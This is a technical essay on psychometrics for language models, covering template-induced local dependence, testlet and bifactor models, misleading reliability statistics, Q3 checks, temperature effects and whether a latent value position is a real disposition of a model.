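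Even when θ is cleanly separated from β, it still reflects a tendency to give the admirable answer. A model trained to make a good impression answers yes to "I admit my mistakes" and no to "I bend the truth when it suits me", as an honest model would. Both items also discriminate well between the trained model and one without that training. Pairs of statements matched for desirability reduce this influence but give less information about a model's overall level.

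## What happens when items share a template?

A response bias affects a model's answers to every item, but other influences affect only a group of items, usually because someone wrote them from the same template. Take the question "A nurse could get five patients treated sooner by lying to their insurance company. Would it be wrong for her to lie?" A researcher can turn it into a set of nine items about honesty by changing the nurse to a doctor or a pharmacist, and the five patients to two or fifty. Language models can write such items even faster. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, warn that automatic item writing has created a new quality problem, the unintended repetition of wording and settings.

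### Which template effects do harm?

A template does no harm if it affects all models in the same way. Suppose the insurance frame makes lying seem more excusable and so lowers every model's log-odds of a yes by 0.6 on all nine items. If the items have a discrimination of 1.5, a 2PL fit will place their difficulties 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 higher. Given a model's θ, its answer to one of these items still doesn't help predict its answer to another.

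A shared frame does harm when models react to it differently. One model may treat a false insurance claim as fraud and another as part of a nurse's duty to her patients, even though both are equally strict about lying elsewhere. Suppose the items have a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and all the models in a group are at θ = 1. For half of them, the frame has the same effect as raising θ by one unit, so they answer yes with probability σ(2.25) = 0.90. For the other half, it has the same effect as lowering θ by one unit, so the probability is σ(−0.75) = 0.32.

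If the answers were independent, 38 per cent of these models would say yes to both of two such items. The actual figure is 46 per cent. With five items from the frame, 30 per cent say yes to all five, compared with 9 per cent under independence. These models have the same θ, so θ can't account for the association. (Carry-over between answers in one conversation can produce a similar pattern, so a researcher who wants to study templates should ask each item in a new conversation.)

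### The testlet model

Educational testers know this problem from reading tests, where several questions concern the same passage. They call such a group of items a testlet and add a term for it to the 2PL:

logit P = a_i(θ_m − b_i + γ_mt)

P is the probability that model m says yes to item i, and t is the template of that item. The new term γ_mt (gamma) is how far the template moves this model along the scale. It averages zero across models because b_i absorbs any movement they share. Its variance σ_t² measures how strong the dependence is, and when it is zero, the equation reduces to the 2PL. The term resembles the prompt shift in the crossed model, but it applies to one template's items instead of the whole questionnaire.

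In the more general bifactor model, every item depends on a general factor and on a factor for its own group:

logit P = a_i θ_m + c_i s_mt + d_i

Here s_mt is the model's position on the template factor, which has a variance of 1, and c_i is the item's sensitivity to that factor. The testlet model is the special case in which c_i = a_i σ_t (Luo, 2018, *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*). If σ_t is 0.8, an item with a discrimination of 1.5 must have a template sensitivity of 1.2, and an item with a discrimination of 0.5 must have a template sensitivity of 0.4.

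This restriction reduces the number of parameters. For four templates with five items each, the testlet model has four variances, while the bifactor model has 20 sensitivities. But the restriction may be wrong. Whether a language model accepts the lie that helps fifty patients might depend heavily on its view of insurers and hardly at all on its general strictness about lying. That item would have a high c and a low a, which the testlet model doesn't allow.

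### What a shared template does to reliability

Suppose every item has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from the trait, 0.2 from the template and 0.5 from noise specific to the item. A researcher adds up the answers to 20 items, five from each of four templates. The trait is the same in all 20 items, so it contributes 20² × 0.3 = 120 to the variance of the total. Each template contributes 5² × 0.2 = 5, so the four contribute 20. The noise differs from item to item, so it contributes only 20 × 0.5 = 10. The total variance is 150, and the true reliability, the trait's share, is 120/150 = 0.80.

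Cronbach's alpha for J items is

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Cronbach's alpha for these 20 items is 20/19 × (1 − 20/150) = 0.91. The formula uses only the item variances and the total variance, so it can't separate covariance due to the trait from covariance due to the template.

| 20 items in | Trait | Templates | Noise | Alpha | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
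| 20 templates | 120 | 4 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 templates | 120 | 8 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 templates | 120 | 20 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 1 template | 120 | 80 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The questionnaire with one template has the highest alpha and the lowest true reliability. A researcher who relied on its alpha of 0.95 would put the standard error of a total score at 3.2, when it is 9.5. Adding items from the same template would widen the gap between alpha and true reliability. With 100 items, alpha would be 0.99 and true reliability 0.59. Extra runs don't solve the problem either, because the template's effect on a model's answers stays the same from run to run.

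A high alpha can also coexist with other kinds of misfit. In Song and Hong (2026), *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, a language model answered 14 questions about digital skills as 1,300 personas. Alpha was about 0.94 on both subscales, close to the values for 6,245 Korean adults. But on 12 of the 14 questions, the language model's answers were much more predictable than expected under a Rasch-type model fitted to the adults' answers.

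### How the largest template can take over θ

A 2PL weights items unequally, which can make the problem worse. Suppose ten of the 20 items come from the insurance template and the other ten each have a template of their own. The answers to any two insurance items correlate at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, while all other pairs correlate at 0.3. No single latent position can reproduce both correlations, so the fit can only approximate them. The table shows a one-factor least-squares fit, converted to 2PL discriminations. Its second row uses a stronger template and a weaker trait.

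| Trait and template variance | Insurance items | Other items | All items, if none shared a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The trait affects all 20 items equally, but the insurance items appear to discriminate better because θ moves towards whatever explains the most covariance, and ten items from one template supply 45 highly correlated pairs. In the second row, θ mostly measures how models answer questions about lying to insurers, and the items that would correct this have discriminations near zero.

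Even in the first row, weighting the items by the one-factor fit raises the insurance template's share of the variance in the total score from 13 to 21 per cent. A researcher who then shortened the questionnaire by keeping the most discriminating items would keep the near-copies.

However, similar items don't always have high discriminations. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which items closer in meaning to the rest of the test had lower discriminations. Similarity should inflate discriminations only in a group of items large enough to pull θ towards itself, and items outside that group can lose discrimination, as in the table.

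### Paired choices that share an option

Forced choices can depend on each other even if they have no common frame. Suppose one item asks a model to choose between telling a painful truth and keeping a promise, and another asks it to choose between telling the same truth and sparing a friend's feelings. If A is the painful truth, B the promise and C the friend's feelings, the noise in the two differences of utility is

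ε_A − ε_B and ε_A − ε_C

Each difference has a variance of 2. If ε_A is the same in both items, the differences have a covariance of 1, so they correlate at 0.5 even among models with identical trait positions. If the shared option is on the right in one item and on the left in the other, and the researcher codes every choice of the right-hand option as 1, the correlation becomes −0.5, and a search for only positive correlations would miss it.

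A language model draws new sampling noise for every answer, so ε_A is not exactly the same in separate conversations. Only the model's preference for or against that option, beyond what its traits explain, persists between them. If this preference makes up 60 per cent of the noise variance, the correlation is 0.3.

The problem grows quickly when a researcher pairs every option with every other. Ten options give 45 items, one for each pair, and each option appears in nine of them. Two items chosen at random have a 36 per cent chance of sharing an option. All 45 answers depend on just ten stable utilities, and because choices depend on the differences between utilities, at most nine of those differences can be independent.

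Okada and colleagues avoided the problem by using each statement only once. A researcher who wants to reuse options can give each model m a term δ for each option, so that the log-odds of choosing R over L include δ_mR − δ_mL. These terms work like γ in the testlet model, but an option's term is added when the option appears as R and subtracted when it appears as L.

### Checking for leftover correlations

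The usual check for local dependence is a statistic called Q3, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It has three steps:

1. Fit a one-dimensional IRT model and estimate θ for every language model.
2. Subtract the predicted probability of a yes from each answer. If the prediction is 0.68, a yes leaves a residual of 0.32 and a no leaves one of −0.68.
3. Correlate the residuals of two items across the language models.

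This correlation is the Q3 of the pair. If θ explained everything that the two items share, one might expect it to be zero, but the expected value is slightly negative. The estimate of θ comes from the same answers as the residuals, and in the 1PL it is the value at which a respondent's residuals add up to zero. If one residual is positive, the others must therefore be negative on average. For J items whose residuals have equal variance, the mean correlation has to be

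−1/(J − 1)

which is −0.05 for 20 items and −0.25 for five. The adjusted form of Q3 corrects for this by subtracting the mean of all the pairs from each value. Many researchers flag a pair if the result is above 0.20.

In Song and Hong's analysis of the human answers, where each subscale has seven items, no raw correlation was above 0.20, but the adjustment raised two above it, to 0.223 and 0.213. One item pair concerned setting up hardware and the other setting up software. With seven items, we would expect a mean near −0.17, so a raw correlation of 0.06 would be enough to give an adjusted value of 0.22. The main comparisons didn't change when the researchers dropped one item from each pair.

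Q3 cannot detect a template that every item shares. In the example with four templates, suppose the fit removes each model's average, as the 1PL roughly does. Q3 is then 0.20 for two items from the same template and −0.12 for two from different templates. After adjustment, the values are 0.25 and −0.07, so the check detects the shared templates. But if all 20 items come from one template, every pair has a Q3 of −0.05 and an adjusted value of zero, because the estimate of θ has absorbed the template's entire effect. The questionnaire with the worst reliability in the earlier table would therefore pass this check.

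### Simulated reference values

The cutoff of 0.20 isn't adjusted for the number of respondents. The table shows how many of the 190 pairs among 20 items would exceed it by chance if the respondents were independent and templates had no effect.

| Language models | Standard deviation of a correlation | Pairs above 0.20 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 31 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 4 |
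| 192 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

A better method is to simulate the reference values. The researcher fits the one-dimensional model, then uses the estimated parameters to generate many artificial tables with the same numbers of respondents and items. These tables satisfy local independence by construction. The researcher refits the model to each table and computes Q3 to see which values occur by chance. A pair in the real data deserves attention only if its Q3 exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the simulated values.

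Song and Hong used simulation to assess a related statistic, the size of the largest pattern left in the residuals. Values below 1.5 are usually considered acceptable. In data simulated from their fitted model, the value averaged 1.21 and almost always lay between 1.20 and 1.24. The values in the real data, 1.63 and 1.62, exceed both limits. However, a value of 1.4 would have met the usual guideline despite being far above the simulated range.

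Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also changed how the residuals are computed, estimating the latent position for each pair from all the other items. This removes the cause of the negative bias but introduces a positive bias. If the estimated position is too low, the predictions for both items are too low, and both residuals are too high. The bias is noticeable in their tables, which have only 48 rows, so they generated ten artificial tables for each real one to find out what values to expect.

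### Why a few dozen models are not enough

With 50 models, the adjusted Q3 of a pair with a true value of 0.25 will usually fall between −0.03 and 0.53, so a list of flagged pairs is unreliable. The average over all pairs that share a template is much more informative. The example has 40 such pairs, and under local independence the standard deviation of their average is only about 0.02. A researcher who knows the templates in advance can therefore detect that they matter even with 50 models, provided the models are independent of one another.

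Estimating how much each template matters is harder. In the example, the template variance is 0.2. If the trait positions were known, the 95 per cent interval for one template's variance would run from about 0.08 to 0.32 with 50 models, and from 0.03 to 0.37 with 25. The bifactor model is even harder to estimate because it adds another slope for every item.

The simulations that support these models mostly use larger samples. Luo compared three estimation methods with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 simulated respondents and reports convergence problems when both the sample and the template variance were small. He also cites an earlier study in which the 1PL version of the testlet model gave accurate estimates with 200 respondents.

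Residual correlations also vary more by chance when some of the models are related. If 50 rows consist of ten models in five nearly identical versions each, the standard deviation of the correlations is about what it would be with ten respondents, 0.33 instead of 0.14. Simulated tables with 50 independent respondents would then give a range of reference values that is far too narrow, and peculiarities of one model family would look like dependence between items. The simulation should therefore reproduce the families too.

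### Evidence from tests and grading rubrics

The largest published check uses questions with an answer key. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted a three-parameter model to five benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using answers from between 3,467 and 4,680 language models. The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success to the 2PL.

| Benchmark | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Above 0.30 |
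|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC (science questions) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and suggest shared templates or topics as the likely cause of the exceptions, but they did not test this explanation. Low percentages of dependent pairs also don't show whether the dependence affects a few items or most of them, because a large set of items contains very many pairs. If every item in a bank of 839, the size of their ARC bank, belonged to a family of ten near-copies, only 1.1 per cent of all pairs would share a family.

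Yazdani and colleagues offer more direct evidence that similar wording is associated with dependence between items. Their items are criteria from grading rubrics, such as including certain content or avoiding certain errors. The respondents are 48 sampled answers to one prompt, and another language model judges whether each answer meets each criterion. The answers can differ in latent position because all the criteria are applied to the same text. Across four datasets, overall quality accounted for 73 to 85 per cent of the association between criteria. The share of pairs with leftover dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the simulated rate among the most similarly worded pairs, and within 0.7 points of that rate among the least similar.

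Wording may be only part of the explanation, since two criteria with similar text often concern the same fact. Still, the result suggests that a researcher can look for pairs likely to be locally dependent before collecting any answers. Huang and colleagues have language models rate pairs of test items on structure, such as sentence pattern and shared vocabulary, and on meaning, such as theme and setting. They report that these ratings match signs of local dependence better than conventional measures of text similarity do. Such ratings could help when a study has too few language models to estimate Q3 for individual pairs.

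In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a different statistic, the modification index, which estimates how much a factor model's fit would improve if two items could covary beyond what their factors explain. They analysed six benchmarks and more than 4,000 language models from a leaderboard, drawing repeated samples of items because the full set was too large. Some pairs of items remained associated under all six factor structures they tried, including a bifactor model with a factor for each benchmark.

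They also assigned the items to benchmarks at random and refitted the models, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the groups in a bifactor model are real. Predictions of held-out answers were more informative. The plain bifactor model had an RMSEA of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.95. Letting its benchmark factors correlate improved the RMSEA to 0.04 but lowered the AUROC to 0.77, which suggests that the extra flexibility fitted noise. A researcher could run the same test on a value questionnaire by shuffling the template labels, refitting the testlet model, and checking whether the real labels predict held-out answers better than the shuffled ones.

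Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so the thousands of models in their study and in Li and colleagues' study amount to fewer independent ones.

None of these analyses covers language models' answers to a value questionnaire, so the figures don't show how strong template effects are there. They could be stronger, because a science question has the same correct answer in every version, and a capable model will give it each time. Whether a lie is wrong may depend on who tells it, to whom and why, so models have more room to react differently to the same frame.

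### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to use one item per template. This is clearly the best choice if the researcher can write 20 different templates, and in the running example it gives an alpha and a true reliability of 0.90. If only four templates exist, keeping one item from each wastes the rest. Alpha is then accurate, but the reliability is only 0.63.

A researcher can instead keep all 20 items, add up the five answers within each template, and treat the four sums as the items.

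| Treatment of the answers | Alpha | True reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate items from four templates | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| One item from each of the four templates | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Four sums of five items | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 items from 20 templates | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The sums contain the same information about the trait as before, and alpha now measures it correctly because differences between templates count as error. The sums run from 0 to 5, so the GRM can treat them as graded answers, though with few models the researcher may have to merge some grades. If the templates differ in size, averages are better than sums because they keep the largest template from dominating the total. However, the fit gives no discrimination or location for single items.

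Testlet terms keep the item parameters and correct the standard errors, but they require several templates and enough models to estimate the template variances. If every item comes from the same template, θ_m and γ_mt can't be separated, just as a model's position can't be separated from the prompt shift under a single prompt. With a few dozen models, a researcher could let the templates share one variance and put a prior on it.

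The fourth remedy is to cross templates with values, so that each frame supplies items about several values. The insurance frame might ask whether it is wrong for the nurse to lie to the insurer (honesty), to report a colleague's mistake to the insurer (loyalty), and to treat a friend before patients who have waited longer (fairness). Other frames would ask corresponding questions about an office or a school. If v stands for the value, the model becomes

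logit P = a_i(θ_mv − b_i + γ_mt)

The four kinds of item pair now have different covariances, listed below for the variances from the running example and a correlation of r between any two values.

| Pair of items | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Same value, same template | 0.3 + 0.2 |
| Same value, different templates | 0.3 |
| Different values, same template | 0.3r + 0.2 |
| Different values, different templates | 0.3r |

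Subtracting the last row from the one above it isolates the template variance, even if the values are correlated. A questionnaire about honesty alone has only the first two rows, and if it uses a single template, it has only the first. Crossing values with templates also improves comparisons between one model's scores on different values. If the honesty and loyalty items use the same templates equally often and have equal discriminations, γ cancels out of the difference between the two scores.

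This design assumes that a frame shifts a model's answers by the same amount on every value. That could be wrong if, for example, a hospital setting made a model more lenient about lying but stricter about queue-jumping. Items that share both a frame and a value would then correlate more strongly than the effects of the frame and the value together predict. A researcher can test for this with two or more items in each combination of frame and value. In every frame, each value also needs some items where "yes" expresses the value and some where "no" does. Otherwise, a frame that only makes a model say yes more often would look like a shift in its values.

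## What does a latent position mean for a respondent that answers by chance?

Each of these IRT models gives a probability of a yes, whether or not it includes terms for bias, prompts and templates. For the item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, that probability was 0.68 at θ = 1. Most IRT fits don't require any respondent to have a 0.68 chance of saying yes, although that reading is natural for a language model because it samples its answers.

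### Whose probability is it?

Holland (1990) discussed two readings of the probability. Under the random sampling reading, a probability of 0.68 at θ = 1 means that 68 per cent of all language models at that position say yes to the item, and each of them might give the same answer every time. Under the "stochastic subject" reading, it means that each model at that position says yes in 68 per cent of its runs. Rasch used the second reading in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, where he assigned a probability of a correct answer to each encounter between a person and an item.

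The individual reading corresponds to estimating every θ jointly with the item parameters, and the group reading to marginal maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues report that the group reading may be a sounder basis for statistical inference.

If 68 per cent of the models at θ = 1 say yes, each model may have a 0.68 chance of saying yes, or each may have a fixed answer that is yes for 68 per cent of them. Distinguishing these readings requires asking each model at least twice, in separate conversations. A model's two answers will always match if its answer is fixed, but will match only 56 per cent of the time (0.68² + 0.32²) if it has a 0.68 chance of saying yes each time.

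Language models seem to repeat their answers more consistently than one might expect. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice on 2,262 everyday dilemmas and sampled 20 responses to each at a temperature of 1. Even on dilemmas that split human annotators evenly, a model recommended its more frequent choice more than 91 per cent of the time on average. Two responses from the same model to the same dilemma would therefore match at least 84 per cent of the time on average. The study didn't estimate latent positions, so its figures don't show how much models at the same θ differ.

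### Asking Mr Brown again

For people, treating a response probability as a property of one individual has always needed a thought experiment. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook on test theory uses one from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Someone asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, wipes his memory of the question, and asks again. Mr Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. The proportion of yeses over many rounds is his probability of saying yes. His memory has to be wiped because a real person would remember his first answer, get bored or change his mind.

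A researcher can come close to running this experiment on a language model. Answering a question doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and a new conversation contains nothing from the previous one if no memory feature carries notes between them. The researcher also has to keep the model's settings fixed. Takayama and Shimizu warn that even separate sessions don't guarantee independent answers. They cite a study in which GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for identical requests, even with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed.

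People and language models would still differ even if we could wipe a person's memory. Mr Brown would return to the state he was in just before the question, with his upbringing, his mood and whatever he read that morning. The corresponding state of a language model consists of its weights and its prompt, and the researcher writes the prompt. The model therefore has one probability of answering yes to "Is a white lie wrong?" under a bare instruction and another under a page of advice on tact. Both probabilities are properties of the model, and neither is more truly its own unless the researcher can say why one prompt should count for more.

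### Does one position fit the whole profile?

Repeated questioning gives each model a probability for each item. An individual reading of the 2PL also requires a single θ to reproduce all of a model's probabilities. In this example, three statements about honesty have a = 1.5 and locations of −1, 0 and 1, and the last column gives a model's answer probabilities.

| Location of the statement | 2PL prediction at θ = 0 | Model's actual probability |
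|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Expected number of yeses | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The statements discriminate equally, so the estimate of θ depends only on the total. With many runs, this model gets a θ of 0, the same as a model that matches the predictions. But it always rejects the middle statement and accepts the strictest one half the time. The root-mean-square gap between its probabilities and the predictions is 0.36. Predicting 0.50 for every statement would do almost as well, with a gap of 0.41.

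A single run wouldn't reveal any of this. The model would accept either the first statement alone or the first and third, and accepting only the first is one of the two most likely patterns for a respondent at θ = 0. Ten runs would be enough to raise doubts, since a statement whose true probability of acceptance is 0.50 would get ten noes in a row only about one time in a thousand. With a full questionnaire, a researcher could estimate a model's θ from half the items and use it to predict the model's probabilities on the other half. The size of the prediction errors matters more than a significance test, which will reject any model's fit given enough runs.

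This check is needed even when the 2PL fits the whole table well. A large group of language models at θ = 0 could each have fixed answers to the three statements. Suppose a third of them accept only the first statement, another third accept the first two, and the rest are spread over the other combinations in the proportions that independent answers would give. The shares of yes across the group are then 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18, and the answers to different statements are independent. The 2PL therefore describes the group perfectly, even though each language model's probability of answering yes to any statement is either 0 or 1.

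Fitting counts without the extra term for each combination of model and item assumes the individual reading. If a researcher runs each of these models 100 times and treats the counts as 100 independent answers governed by one θ, the models that accept all three statements get an infinitely high estimate of θ and those that reject all three get an infinitely low one, even though all of them are at θ = 0 under the group reading.

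### Differences between people and causes within a person

Ellis and van den Wollenberg, in *Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models* (1993), used the term "local homogeneity" for the assumption that the curve for the group also holds for each member, and showed that it doesn't follow from the other assumptions of an IRT model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), described it as untestable in people, because a test would require brainwashing them between repeated questions, as in the Mr Brown example. We can test it for language models, at least under a given prompt, by comparing profiles as in the table.

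Borsboom and colleagues also ask whether a latent variable causes a person's answers. They accept that differences in intelligence may cause differences in test scores between people, but deny that the same model shows Einstein's intelligence causing his answers. In a standard IRT model, Einstein's θ is a constant, so it can't vary together with anything. On their view, saying that he would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent only compares him with someone else.

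They contrast intelligence with height. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the upper shelves, just as a taller person could, so height has the same effect within a person as between people. For psychological traits, there is evidence that the structure within a person can differ from the structure between people. Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people who each had a different structure, with one latent variable in some, two in others, and so on. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the differences between these people very well.

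Borsboom and colleagues suggest that some traits may distinguish people from one another without having any effect within each person. If a trait is very stable, a person's answers vary over time only through error, so their answers to different items are almost uncorrelated over time. They call such a trait "locally irrelevant". A language model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings is an extreme case, because its answers to separately asked items aren't correlated at all across runs.

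Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within the individual, not only between individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credited this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models.

Researchers could use training to test whether honesty works within a language model as it does between models. Suppose they train a model at θ = 0 on examples about lying for gain until its probability of accepting the first statement in the table rises from 0.82 to 0.95, the value expected at θ = 1. If honesty works the same way within the model, its probabilities of accepting the other two statements should rise from 0.50 to 0.82 and from 0.18 to 0.50, even though neither statement was in the training examples. If only the first probability rises, the training has changed one answer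 without changing the supposed trait.

### What temperature does to the scale

All of these probabilities depend on the temperature. As in the earlier example of runs at mixed temperatures, a temperature of T divides the log-odds of a yes by T, provided that the language model answers directly with one token (a unit of text, here the word "yes" or "no"). If the 2PL holds at T = 1, then

P(yes) = σ(a(θ − b)/T) = σ((a/T)(θ − b))

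Sampling at temperature T leaves the model's position and the item's location unchanged, but changes the discrimination from a to a/T. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a model at θ = 1 has log-odds of 0.75 of answering yes at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the log-odds double to 1.5, and the probability of a yes rises from 0.68 to 0.82.

| Temperature | Discrimination | Probability of a yes | Information about θ from one answer |
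|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.82 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.999 | 0.12 |

A somewhat lower temperature makes each answer more informative because chance affects it less. But at T = 0.1, the answer is almost certain, so it would barely help distinguish this model from one at θ = 2.

At a temperature of zero, the curve becomes a vertical step at b, so a model with a 0.51 chance of a yes and one with a 0.99 chance both answer yes. A model that said yes to the statements at −1 and 0 and no to the one at 1 would be placed somewhere between 0 and 1, and further runs couldn't narrow that range. Only the group reading is then left, so if a curve fitted to answers collected at zero temperature gives a probability of 0.68, that can only be a share of models.

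Giving all models the same temperature doesn't make their answers equally random. Training may leave one model with more extreme log-odds than another, as if it ran at a lower temperature. If s is this sharpness, the log-odds are s × a(θ − b). A model with θ = 0.5 and s = 2 has log-odds of 1.5 on an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0. An ordinary 2PL, which has no s, would put the model at θ = 1, twice its true value. If the questionnaire instead has items at b = −1, 0 and 1, the estimate is 0.61, because the model is more likely than one with s = 1 to accept the items below its position but less likely to accept the one above. Items on both sides of the models' positions limit the error. They also let the researcher estimate s for each model, given answer probabilities or many runs.

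The rule of dividing by T fails when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of a yes is then a sum over all the texts the model might write, each weighted by its own probability, and the temperature affects every word of those texts. Lowering the temperature can therefore reverse the model's usual answer instead of making it more frequent. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning in eleven ways. Ten have a probability of 0.068 each and always lead to a yes, and one has a probability of 0.32 and always leads to a no. At T = 1, the probability of a yes is 0.68. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings and rescales them to add up to 1, which lowers the probability of a yes to 0.31. At zero temperature, the model always says no.

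When a model reasons before answering, a researcher can't learn how likely it was to give an answer from the probability of the final word, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. The only way to estimate that likelihood is to repeat the whole process, including the reasoning.

### When is a 50 per cent rate indifference?

It seems fair to call a model with θ = b undecided if it says yes half the time under every wording and option order. A model that reasons before answering may also reach a firm yes in half its runs and a firm no in the other half. That model is undecided before it starts reasoning, though no single response will look hesitant.

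A model that mostly follows the order of the options can also say yes about half the time, as in Scherrer and colleagues' moral scenarios. Suppose the order adds 4 to the log-odds of a yes when "yes" comes first and subtracts 4 when it comes second. A model with log-odds of 0.75 on the content alone then says yes 99 per cent of the time in one order and 4 per cent in the other. The average is 51 per cent, which converts back to log-odds of only 0.06, so the model's leaning almost disappears from the estimate. Averaging the two log-odds, 4.75 and −3.25, recovers the 0.75. A term for option order in the IRT model also separates the leaning from the effect of order, so it is better than pooling the answers from both orders. But if every answer is yes in one order and no in the other, the researcher can't estimate the leaning from the counts and needs the language model's own probabilities.

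### Fitting the probabilities themselves

Some models report the probability of each answer option, which makes it unnecessary to estimate a probability from repeated runs. Takayama and Shimizu use these probabilities directly in a 2PL, together with ordinary right/wrong answers from models that don't report any. If q is the reported probability for a model and an item, and P is what the 2PL predicts, they choose the parameters that minimize

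−Σ [q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

When q is 0 or 1, this is the negative log-likelihood of a yes/no answer. For values in between, it no longer corresponds to the probability of any data, but minimizing it still gives sensible estimates if the 2PL predicts the average of q correctly. Economists introduced the method in 1996 to model participation rates in pension plans.

At the minimum, every model's θ satisfies

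Σ a_j q_j = Σ a_j P_j(θ)

where the sum runs over the items. So two models with the same weighted average of probabilities get the same θ, however different their profiles. The model with probabilities of 1.00, 0.00 and 0.50 still lands at θ = 0. Exact probabilities make the misfit easy to see, but they don't remove it.

Takayama and Shimizu applied the method to MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They combined 6,465 entries from a public leaderboard that recorded probabilities, 57 from another that recorded only whether each answer was right, and 22 models that appeared in both. They fitted each subject separately.

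In high school government and politics, models with similar average probabilities fell into separate bands when the researchers plotted θ against those averages. One band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral, an open-weight model. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted the averages by discrimination. They correctly point out that the equation above makes this near-merging almost inevitable, so it doesn't show that model families answer alike.

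For the 22 shared models, right/wrong answers collected at zero temperature generally gave higher θs than probabilities did. When the researchers replaced each set of probabilities with its likeliest option, average accuracy moved much closer to the other leaderboard's figures. Much of the gap therefore comes from zero temperature, at which a model always gives its likeliest answer. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 and each of three wrong ones 0.20, it scores 1 on right/wrong answers but 0.40 on probabilities. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects, and the prompts also differed.

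In simulations where probabilities and sampled answers had the same average by design, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with yes/no answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with yes/no answers. But adding a few models with yes/no answers to a sample that had only probabilities made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives a noisy yes/no answer the same weight as a more precise probability.

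This method would suit value questions, though nobody appears to have used it for them yet. Getting a model's probability for "A white lie to spare feelings is wrong" takes one request instead of a hundred or more runs. For direct answers at a temperature of 1, probabilities and sampled answers should agree, as they did in Contreras's study. The method would be wrong for a table that mixes such probabilities with zero-temperature answers or with answers given after reasoning.

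### Is θ a disposition of the model?

Borsboom and colleagues think that anyone who uses a latent variable model must assume that θ refers to something real. Suppose a researcher estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane. The researcher could be wrong, and the theory even gives the probability of that error. They argue that the researcher can be wrong only if there is a true order of John and Jane by intelligence.

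The case for treating a latent position as a tendency to answer in a certain way is in one way stronger for a language model than for a person. The model's weights exist before anyone asks a question, and together with the prompt and settings they fix the probability of every answer. A model that would say yes to a statement in 68 per cent of runs has that tendency even if nobody ever asks it about the statement.

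But this shows only that the model has a separate tendency for each item, not that one tendency lies behind them all. A good fit doesn't show a common tendency either. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the Rasch model perfectly fitted coin tosses scored as test answers. Two models might also have the same θ for different reasons, just as two people may fail the same puzzle because one forgets the pattern and the other can't rotate it mentally. One model might reject lies because of the harm to the person deceived, and another because its training punished anything that looked like deceit. They could then give different answers about a harmless lie.

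A disposition would be the best explanation if a model's θ predicted its probabilities on new items, training on some items moved the others along their curves, and θ predicted what the model does outside the questionnaire. The results of Taubenfeld and colleagues cast doubt on the third condition. They had the 25 models rate general statements about the advice they give, then compared the ratings with the advice the models gave on dilemmas that divided people. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

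That contrast alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the midpoint of the rating scale and an even split of recommendations across the dilemmas needn't correspond to the same θ. If the dilemmas make acting quickly attractive, any respondent will give many impulsive recommendations. The rankings are better evidence, since they don't depend on where the midpoints lie. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice than models that rated themselves lower. Either the ratings measure something other than a disposition to give such advice, such as a response bias, or the two kinds of item don't share a dimension.

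### Is it only a summary?

A more modest view is that θ summarizes a model's answers to items of a certain kind, much as socio-economic status summarizes income, education and neighbourhood. We can use socio-economic status without believing that it exists apart from these and causes them. On this view, the model with probabilities of 1.00, 0.00 and 0.50 poses no problem. It accepts half of such statements on average, so we can predict how many of the next hundred similar statements it will accept, but not which ones.

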